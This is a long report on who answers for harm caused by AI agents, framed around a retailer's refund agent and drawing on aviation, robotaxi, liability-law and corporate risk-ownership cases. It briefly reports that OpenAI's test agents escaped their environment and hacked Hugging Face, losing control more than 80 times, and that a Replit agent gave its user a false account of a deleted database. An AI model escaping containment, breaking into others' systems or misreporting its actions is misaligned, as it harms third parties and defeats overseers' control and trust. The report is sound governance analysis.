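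The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. Scripps News reported in July that Boeing could again certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (*FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety efforts*, 2026). The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). This authority covers individual aircraft as they leave the factory, whereas the dispute over MCAS was about approving a design.

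A retailer will also depend on insiders, because the agent's developers and its model supplier understand it best. They can run most of the tests, but someone outside the team should approve any new power that could cause serious harm. The team should have to report every known problem to that person without being asked. The refund agent shouldn't pay large claims based only on the photo-inspection agent's report, since that would repeat the mistake of relying on one sensor.

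The day before the first crash, a third pilot in the cockpit of the same aircraft recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the system. They landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew didn't know what had worked. The retailer's clerks should therefore record how they stopped a misbehaving agent, even if it did no damage.

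### Cruise and Waymo

California lets companies introduce self-driving cars in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to offer rides to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2023, the commission allowed General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

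On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a safe response to a crash, but here it made her injuries worse. An agent's safe response can cause harm in the same way, for example if it reverses a whole batch of payments after an error in only one of them.

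The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The agency said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that employees had tried to play the whole video to regulators but had connection problems, and that they hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

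The fines were small compared with the other consequences. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned and it dismissed nine other executives. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion. Better disclosure might have kept the regulator's trust while Cruise fixed the software.

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. It didn't offer the public driverless rides on freeways until November 2025. Each expansion brought new streets or higher speeds, so Waymo could test one kind of difficulty before adding another.

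Waymo's safety record so far is good. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) reports that its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. The company's figures for 127 million miles, up to September 2025, show a reduction of about 90%. Waymo produced both comparisons, and they depend on estimates of how often human drivers crash on similar roads, but the difference is large enough that moderate errors in those estimates wouldn't erase it.

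Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing death rates takes far more miles of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The retailer's figure of 3,000 clean refunds comes from the same calculation. They concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before companies put the cars into service. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so the same version didn't drive all of its miles.

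A good average can also hide a specific fault. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, including some after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. That December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles. Every car running the same software may share a fault, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't spread to other drivers. Similarly, the refund agent could have a low overall error rate and still mishandle every complaint about one product.

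Slow expansion was probably not the only reason Waymo succeeded. It also had a long head start and a wealthy parent company, and it may have had better technology. Cruise's permits went through stages too. The DMV's decision shows that permission to expand can depend on how honestly a company reports a failure, as well as on how often it fails.

### Where the comparisons break down

The FAA could use engine failure rates because an engine changes little from one month to the next. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, an engine type will have about five shutdowns in 250,000 hours, which is enough for a rough estimate. If the refund agent makes one serious error in 50,000 refunds, the retailer will wait about 125 days to see five errors. A supplier that replaces its model every three months will have withdrawn the version the agent started with by then.

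Airlines also pool their evidence. An airline with ten aircraft can rely on the record of every similar engine in the world, while a retailer usually knows only what its own agent has done. Model suppliers could collect reports of serious failures from all their customers and publish them. That would help with faults in the model. But each deployer uses different instructions, tools and permissions, so another company's clean record would still be weak evidence that one's own agent is safe.

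Attackers make past error rates even less reliable. They look for ways to exploit an agent's weaknesses and share what they find, which doesn't happen with engines. Trading limits are less vulnerable to attackers. An enforced limit on Knight's positions would have worked whether a technician, a software fault or a criminal had caused the orders.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection to treating software like an engine part. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that reliability and safety are different properties. A component can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause an accident, because the specification was wrong or the components interact badly. MCAS, for example, responded as designed to a false reading. If a refund agent's rules let customers claim twice for one item, counting how often the agent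 breaks its rules would also miss the problem.

An earlier experiment by Leveson and John Knight casts doubt on another idea from aviation, that a second independent system makes failure very unlikely. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), students separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. If two AI models each miss 1% of bad refunds, the retailer can't assume that both will miss only one in 10,000. The models may have learned from similar data and so wrongly approve refunds for the same complaints. A check by ordinary software, such as comparing the refund with the order's price, is more likely to fail on different cases.

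Another weakness of trading limits is that they only work for harm that can be counted. A broker can add up its positions in dollars, and it can usually sell unwanted shares, even at a loss. Some harm from agents can be counted too, for example by the number of customer records an agent can open. But a retailer has no similar measure of how serious it is when an agent reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner, or gives a customer dangerous advice about a faulty heater. A limit of ten such incidents a minute would allow far too many.

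All three industries also had an outside authority that could stop the activity. The FAA could shorten a route overnight, and the DMV could take a company's cars off the road. No equivalent body licenses refund agents, so the retailer would have to give this power to someone inside the company, who may face the same pressure that Boeing's employees reported when they judged their employer's aircraft.

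## Who answers in law when an agent causes harm

A retailer doesn't need a licence to run a refund agent, but the law still applies if the agent causes harm. If the agent emails a customer's new address to her violent former partner, the retailer, its managers and its engineers may all have to answer in law, but for different things.

| | Question | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| *Liability* | Who pays compensation or faces punishment? | The retailer, as a company |
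| *Accountability* | Who has to explain what happened? | An executive, to the board, and the retailer, to the data protection regulator |
| *Responsibility* | Who had the task of preventing it? | The engineer who should have restricted where the agent could send messages |

An executive may therefore have to explain an engineer's mistake, and the retailer may have to pay for harm caused by poor instructions even if the engineer followed them.

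### Why the agent can't answer for itself

The law gives rights and duties to people and to organisations such as companies, and an AI agent is neither. It owns nothing, so it can't pay compensation, and a court can't fine it or send it to prison. It has no legal duty to carry out a task carefully. Nobody can punish it for giving a false explanation, as Replit's agent did when it wrongly told its user that a deleted database was beyond recovery. Lawyers also use "agent" for someone who acts on another's behalf, but an agent in that sense has to be a legal person.

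Lawmakers could in principle make AI agents legal persons, as companies are, but victims would then be suing something with no money while the deployer kept the profits. Lawmakers could require insurance for each agent, but the deployer would presumably pay the premium, so it would be simpler to make the deployer liable. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but by 2020 it had decided that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

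The deployer usually answers for harm an agent causes, because it chose the task, granted the access, set the limits and benefits from the work. The same reasoning applies to contracts. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If an invoice agent renews a subscription without being asked, the company may well have to pay for it.

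### The airline that disowned its chatbot

The best-known decision on this point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page where Air Canada said it didn't accept applications after the journey. Moffatt flew and then applied, and Air Canada refused.

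Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In the tribunal's view, the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

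The tribunal found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation* because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt suffered a loss by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. This did not make Air Canada liable for every error a chatbot might make, and an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better case. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

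The decision also has limited legal weight because the tribunal, as Business Law Today notes, is not a court. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on the liability of people who use pre-programmed tools. It is still a useful warning for the retailer, because the payment cap does not limit what the agent can promise. If the agent promises a customer a $600 refund on a $200 coat, the payment system will block the refund, but she may already have spent the money. The retailer can avoid this by using ordinary software to insert the amount from the order record into every message.

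### What California's law rules out

California has since barred a version of Air Canada's argument. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor signed the bill in October 2025, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill.

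Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* correctly describes the ban as narrow. A claimant still has to prove her case, usually under the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care (set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill). The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

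Foreseeability will probably be the hardest of these to judge. A retailer can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it may still make the similar argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. That argument would be weak if a prompt injection had caused the disclosure, because six national cyber agencies have published warnings about this risk. It would be stronger if the failure was new and the retailer had restricted the agent's access and messages anyway.

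If the retailer took every reasonable precaution, the customer may get nothing. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap", arguing that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does if nobody could predict or control it. *Strict liability* is one way to compensate the victim anyway. It makes the deployer pay whether or not it was careless. The case for it is that the deployer profits from the agent, sets its limits and can buy insurance, while the victim can do none of this and may be unable to find out what went wrong. The objection is that careful deployers, though they would pay less often than careless ones, would still have to pay for harm they couldn't have prevented, and some would give up useful agents.

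The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it wouldn't help a customer whose refund never arrived. It also applies mainly to manufacturers rather than to the companies that use their products.

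### Duties that apply before any harm

The EU AI Act requires deployers to take precautions, and regulators can fine them even if nobody has been hurt. Most of these duties concern high-risk uses. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and monitor the system. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, report serious incidents, and stop using the system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two.

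The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to the dates below and left the list of deployers' duties unchanged.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support staff in learning how AI works | February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
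| Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for companies to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards by then.

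The refund agent is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses in areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment and essential services, and the list covers sorting job applications but not paying refunds. The retailer would still have to help its staff understand AI. The system's provider is responsible for telling people that they are dealing with AI, but a retailer that builds an agent on another company's model and runs it under its own name is probably the provider.

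A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the system's purpose. If the retailer used a general office agent to choose between job applicants, it would take on the provider's much heavier duties. The original provider would have to give the retailer documentation, details of known weaknesses and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The retailer should check the supplier's terms before giving an agent a new kind of work.

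High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether giving an agent a new model every three months would count as a significant change, which would soon end the exemption. If it doesn't, a company could put an agent to work in November 2027 and avoid the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

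Singapore has issued guidance on AI agents rather than new legal duties. Its framework, launched in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers, set points where a person must approve its actions, and test it before use. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's own announcement, states more broadly that "humans are ultimately accountable". Organisations' liability comes from existing law on matters such as contracts, negligence and personal data. A deployer can ignore the framework without breaking the law, but a claimant might then use the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

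### How responsibility divides between provider and deployer

When one company's agent runs on another company's model, each company controls part of the system. OpenAI divides responsibility according to who runs the agent and who holds its credentials.

| Task | If the retailer runs the agent | If the provider runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the model | Provider | Provider |
| Securing the software and computers the agent runs on | Retailer | Provider |
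| Protecting stored credentials | Retailer | Provider, if its platform stores them |
| Deciding what the credentials allow | Retailer | Retailer |
| Deciding which actions need approval | Retailer | Retailer |

Many agent systems have parts run by different companies. A provider may run the agent while the retailer runs the connector that links it to the payment system. OpenAI holds that the retailer remains responsible for the connector, even though the provider's agent sends the requests.

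Suppose a thief steals the refund agent's credential from the provider's platform and uses it to pay $50,000 to his own cards. The provider failed to protect the credential, but the thief could have done little with it if the retailer had limited it to refunds to the card used for the purchase. Both companies therefore contributed to the loss.

This is a provider's view, and OpenAI benefits if its customers accept that the deployer "remains responsible for the outcome". The guide is useful for planning because it describes who should operate each control, but it is neither a law nor a contract, and a court may divide the loss differently. It includes little about who should pay when the model is at fault, for example if a new version starts to obey instructions hidden in complaints when the old version ignored them. In California, neither company could blame the model's autonomy, because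 the law covers developers as well as users, but the retailer could present evidence that the provider was partly at fault.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract can shift some of the loss between the two companies, but it can't stop a customer from suing the retailer. The Singapore framework recommends clear terms on accountability with outside suppliers. Software suppliers often cap their liability at what the customer paid in the previous year. If the retailer pays $60,000 a year for its model and loses $900,000 under the generous limits, such a cap means it could recover at most $60,000, even if the supplier was entirely to blame. Some AI companies promise to cover customers against copyright claims over what a model writes, but that promise doesn't cover a retailer's losses when its agent overpays.

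A large retailer may be able to negotiate a higher limit on the supplier's liability, while a small one probably has to accept the standard terms. The small retailer can still ask for concessions that cost the supplier little, such as prompt notice of security incidents and access to logs. Without the supplier's logs, a retailer may be unable to prove who caused the loss.

Insurance is becoming less dependable as well. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds them to a company's general liability policy can refuse some claims that the old wording might have covered. Some insurers have begun to sell policies for AI failures. The retailer should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether its policies cover an agent's payments, messages and disclosures.

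The organisation may not need insurance for the payments, because the $5,000 worst case under the tighter limits could easily be less than the *deductible*, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. Insurance is more useful for harm that payment limits cannot contain, such as the disclosure of thousands of customers' records.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned from Hugging Face what had happened.

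California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than AI agents. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing, without adequate monitoring, models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

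In its suit over the Hugging Face hack, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pointing to other laboratories may not help OpenAI much, because if the problem was widely known, OpenAI could have foreseen it.

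OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and controlled the test environment, so it can't blame a separate deployer. The case will therefore show little about how a court would divide a loss between a provider and a retailer, but it may show more about how much care a court expects from a company that knows its agents sometimes escape their limits.

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants people and organisations repaid for money they lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If a court instead counted one violation for each of a million people who had read a misleading statement,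 a defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

A retailer could face a similar claim on a much smaller scale. If it promises on its website that staff review every refund, but the agent pays most of them without review, the promise may be unlawful even if every refund is correct.

### When individuals are liable

California named two OpenAI organisations, but no executives, as defendants. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June over alleged harm to consumers, also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Smalley. Company law usually protects managers and employees from paying for the company's mistakes, but some laws make exceptions.

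The clearest example is the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine the manager only if it proves that they didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regime is more specific than the yearly certificate that a US broker's chief executive signs under the market access rule.

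The case of Carlos Abarca, formerly chief information officer of the bank TSB, gives some idea of what "reasonable steps" means. In 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which it relied on a sister company to build and run. Many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that TSB supervised this supplier and checked its assurances that it was ready.

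A bank executive in charge of an AI agent would be in a similar position with a model supplier. The supplier's word that the agent is safe would probably not be enough of a defence. The executive would have a better one with records of tests, of limits that the bank's own systems enforce, and of the executive's response to each warning. The retailer is outside the regime, but its managers could keep the same records.

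In the United States, the best-known criminal case against a security chief concerned a cover-up. Hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers in 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Prosecutors didn't charge him with failing to prevent the breach, but in 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

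The SEC tried to go further with SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. In 2023, it sued the company and Timothy Brown, its chief information security officer (CISO), for misleading investors about security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but allowed claims about a security statement on the company's website to continue. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025 but said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases, so CISOs can't rely on it for protection.

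Both American cases concerned what a security chief had allegedly hidden or misrepresented, and regulators similarly punished Cruise for leaving out details about a crash. A manager whose agent has caused harm is probably in more danger from giving a false account of it than from the original mistake.

Supporters of personal liability argue that shareholders pay a company's fines, while the managers who took the risk may lose nothing. But the threat of personal liability can discourage people from writing down what they know. The SEC's complaint against SolarWinds quoted internal messages in which employees criticised the company's security, and a CISO who has read it may prefer to report problems by phone. The UK test gives managers a reason to put problems in writing, because a written warning and a prompt response to it are good evidence of reasonable steps.

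## Who inside the organisation should own the risk

A court may take years to decide who was at fault when an agent caused harm, but the retailer has to choose a *risk owner* before its agent pays anyone. This is the named person who decides whether to accept a risk, can stop the activity and answers for the result.

ISO Guide 73, the international standard for risk vocabulary, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk", as reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*. The owner needs both, because a manager without authority can be blamed for a risk but can't manage it. Authority without accountability lets a manager take risks whose consequences fall on others.

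The standard allows an organisation to own a risk, but inside a company the owner should be one person. Packt's *Risk Ownership and Accountability* advises against assigning a risk to a group or department, because then nobody in particular owns it.

### Four tests of ownership

The definition doesn't identify which executive to choose. Four tests follow from it fairly directly.

The risk owner should be someone who gains from the deployment. eSSIF-Lab's *Risk Owner*, from a European project on digital identity, argues that whoever owns an objective must also own its risks, since the authority to pursue the objective includes the authority to manage them. Suppose raising a retailer's cap on automatic refunds from $100 to $500 would save about $85 a day but add $20,000 to its worst-case loss. A manager judged only on costs will raise the cap even if that loss is likely, and a security chief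 judged only on incidents will keep it low even if the loss is very unlikely. Someone who answers for both the savings and the loss also has a reason to find out how often the loss would happen.

The owner should be able to stop the agent. *The AI Security Gap*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, suggests asking who can halt an AI-enabled process, under what conditions and how quickly. If the automatic stop fails and the owner needs half an hour to get permission, the organisation could lose $30,000, even under the tighter limits.

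The owner should control the budget for safeguards. Packt's *Risk owners and control owners* recommends a manager or executive senior enough to fund the response to a risk. For the refund agent, that budget covers the clerks who check large refunds and their weekly practice working without the agent. If another department pays for the clerks, it can cut them to save money without answering for the resulting losses.

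Finally, the owner should see what the agent does through regular figures on wrong refunds, stops, exceptions and near misses. Some of these figures should come from people who didn't build the agent. Knight Capital's chief executive, for example, relied on reviews that hadn't covered what would happen if the trading system malfunctioned.

The risk owner can delegate work, such as shutting down an agent at 3 a.m., to a duty manager, but is still accountable for making sure someone is available to do it.

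### The three lines model

Many companies divide the work of managing risk using the *three lines model* from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line runs the activity and manages its risks day to day. For the refund agent, this is the head of customer service, the clerks and the engineers who keep the agent running. The second line gives expert advice, monitors the first line and challenges its decisions. For example, a security or risk team might ask why the agent needs to search the whole customer database. The third line is internal audit, which independently checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. The board oversees all three and decides how much risk the company will take.

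Responsibility for managing a risk stays with the first line. The IIA's paper applies this even to banks, where the law may require the second line to report directly to the board. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a version written mainly for boards replaced the paper on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new version keeps the same structure, including the first line's ownership of risk.

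The model limits who can sensibly own the agent's risk. An internal auditor who chose the refund cap would later have to audit that choice, which is why the IIA wants auditors to stay out of management decisions. A risk officer who accepted the risk would likewise find it hard to challenge that decision.

In practice, these roles can overlap. The IIA lets one person combine first-line and second-line work, and accepts that the second line is never fully independent of management. In a small retailer, the same person may run both the computer systems and security. Somebody else, such as the finance director, would then have to challenge that person's decisions.

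If clerks, the security team and auditors all check refunds under this model, each group may become less careful because it expects the others to catch errors. Mims reports that the revised version emphasises shared planning more, so that the three lines can find gaps and avoid repeating each other's checks. However, the model is a set of principles and doesn't show that companies which follow it have fewer failures.

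### Six candidates

The likely candidates at the retailer compare roughly as follows. The entries would differ at other companies, and a chief executive can change some of them by reassigning a budget or control of the off switch.

| Candidate | Gains from the agent | Can stop it | Pays for safeguards | Sees what it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service | Yes | Yes, if given the switch | Mostly | Yes, apart from technical logs |
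| CISO | No | Often, by revoking credentials | Security tools only | Security events |
| Chief information officer | Partly | Yes | Technology only | Systems, but few individual refunds |
| Chief risk officer | No | Seldom directly | No | Through reports |
| Chief AI officer | Yes, from AI use in general | Depends on the company | AI projects only | All agents, in little detail |
| Board | Yes, through the whole company | Too slowly | Yes | A few times a year |

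The head of the business unit, here the head of customer service, comes closest to passing all four tests. This person knows how much harm it does to keep customers waiting, employs the clerks who would take over in an outage, and hears complaints first. He or she is best placed to judge whether a $100 cap is worth the delay.

The main objection to making the unit head own the risk is that they may gain too much from the agent. If it saves over $2,000 a day and their annual bonus depends on costs, they will be tempted to explain away a strange pattern of refunds. Some of the harm also falls outside the unit. A leaked address hurts the customer and the company's reputation, but it doesn't appear in the customer service budget. The retailer can reduce this problem by charging the agent's losses to the unit and setting outer limits that the unit can't change. The unit head will probably still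 know little about prompt injection and need advice from someone who understands it.

The best argument for making the CISO the owner is expertise. Security staff understand how attackers think, their teams often have someone on duty around the clock, and they can already revoke credentials. But the CISO gains nothing from faster refunds and has good reason to refuse anything that might lead to an incident. Many agent failures also have nothing to do with security. If the refund agent misreads the returns policy and turns away 300 customers with faulty lamps, the CISO is no better placed than anyone else to notice.

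A CISO may not be free to stop the agent if their boss's department built it. Sweeney's *Majority of CISOs now hold executive level titles IANS reports* covers a survey of more than 600 security leaders, 64% of whom reported to an IT boss, usually the chief information officer (CIO) or chief technology officer.

The CIO controls the systems, and the CIO's staff can stop an agent within minutes, restore an earlier version, and pay for the platform that limits it. This makes the CIO the natural owner of risks that several agents share, such as an outage at the company that supplies their model. The CIO is a weaker candidate to own the risk of a single agent's decisions, because they can see that the refund service is running normally but may not know that it is approving the wrong refunds. The CIO is also usually judged on delivering new systems, and would often be assessing their own department's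 work.

A chief risk officer can see risks across the company that no unit head would notice, such as three units that might each count the same five clerks as their backup. The IIA also allows the chief risk officer to report directly to the board, which makes it easier to deliver unwelcome news. But the role belongs to the second line, and a chief risk officer who accepts the refund agent's risk can't credibly challenge that decision afterwards. The chief risk officer also has neither the clerks nor the budget to act on the risk. Many retailers don't have a chief risk officer at all.

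In *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026), Ryan Whelan, who leads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, says every organisation should have one "responsible executive" with full power to keep the use of AI in check. In many companies, he says, discussions about adopting AI faster are separate from discussions about its risks. A chief AI officer could bring the two together and make sure that fifty agents follow the same rules.

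Whelan is probably right that somebody needs to see all the agents together. It is less clear that the chief AI officer should own each agent's risk. The main risk of a refund agent is that it pays the wrong people, and the chief AI officer knows less about refunds than customer service does. The officer may also be judged on how many agents the company uses. Unit heads could treat anything involving AI as the officer's problem, although they chose the agents' work and keep the savings.

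The board has the strongest formal claim, since it answers to shareholders for the whole company and can overrule everyone else. But it is badly suited to owning one agent's risk, because it meets too rarely to stop anything and, as a group, has the same weakness as a department. It should set the largest loss the company will accept and make sure that each agent has an owner. Albany CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) covers research suggesting that good oversight depends less on how often boards receive reports than on the depth of the discussion and clear decision rights.

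On these tests, the head of the business unit should usually own the risk, within limits that someone else sets. The exception is an agent that serves no particular unit, such as one that repairs the company's servers. The CIO should own that risk, because the CIO effectively acts as the business unit head for such an agent.

### Who owns AI governance now

Companies have not settled on who should own the risk. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports on a survey in which IANS, a security research firm, and Artico Search, an executive recruiter, asked CISOs which executive was primarily accountable for AI governance.

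| Company's annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable | CIO accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% |

At the largest companies, the most common answer was a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22%. Between 15% and 19% of CISOs, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable.

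The fall in the CISO's share from 26% to 7% is too large to be a sampling accident. The chief AI officer's lead over the CIO, 22% to 18%, is much less certain because it is a difference of only three people, 16 to 13, in a sample of 73. Only CISOs answered these questions, and a CIO might describe the same company differently. AI governance is also broader than one agent's risk. A company could have a chief AI officer who writes the rules and still have nobody who can decide whether the refund agent's cap is too high.

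Larger companies are also adding specialists. Among those with revenue of at least $10 billion, 65% had a head of AI security, though most of these heads also had another job. Only 21% of these companies, and 9% of smaller ones, had a fully working board committee on responsible AI.

An IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East found a similar gap lower down the organisation (Gibson, 2026, *AI agents are testing corporate governance*). Although 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, only 17% gave the most common answer, the CIO or CTO, when asked who was responsible for harm caused by an agent. And 37% had estimated the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance and had the board review the figure. IBM sells governance software, but it has little to gain from disagreement over which executive is responsible.

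In the same survey, eight in ten executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations changed a governance policy or framework in response. Some of the incidents may have been too small to justify a change.

### Why CISOs may get the blame

TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (October 2026) warned that companies without a clear owner for AI risk could blame CISOs for incidents the CISOs can't prevent. According to IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), this happens because companies adopted generative AI faster than security teams expected, which left those teams responsible for decisions they hadn't made.

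In *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, Marshall Erwin (2026), CISO of the cloud company Fastly, reports that 73% of organisations in Fastly's survey hold the CISO ultimately accountable for a breach. But IT operations help manage incidents at 69% of them, and only 43% say ownership is clear, while another 43% say it is unclear. The vulnerability may be in one team's software and the affected servers may belong to another, while a third team carries out the response.

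Erwin has an obvious interest in how companies treat CISOs, and Fastly sells security services, but he doesn't argue that CISOs should escape accountability for their own decisions. He wants boards to ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with a known risk and, if the company delayed, who accepted that risk. The second question is more useful for a retailer, because it can record the answer on the day somebody decides to wait.

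Fastly also found that half of "AI-first" organisations lacked clear accountability structures, compared with 23% of the others. Attackers had directly exploited AI in the most recent incident at 44% of the AI-first group and 6% of the rest. Companies that use more AI also have more of it to attack, so these figures don't show that unclear accountability caused the attacks.

IT Brief New Zealand reports on another IANS survey in which 74% of CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI described its ownership as clearly defined, and 81% controlled the budget for AI security. Clear ownership and control of the budget may make CISOs more confident, but confident CISOs may also be more inclined to describe ownership as clear.

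A CISO can avoid part of the problem by refusing to sign for decisions that belong to others. If the head of customer service wants the agent to search the whole customer database, the CISO can explain in writing how many records one query could expose. The head of customer service then either accepts the risk or drops the request, and the record shows who decided. Since some executives can be personally liable, both have a reason to want that record.

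### How responsibility disappears, or lands on the wrong person

Suppose the refund agent emails a customer's address to a stranger. The supplier had updated the model the week before. An engineer had given the agent permission to send messages, and a security reviewer had approved that permission without checking the agent's other permissions. A manager had shortened the tests to meet a launch date, and a clerk had dismissed an alert. Each can truthfully say that the leak wouldn't have happened without the others.

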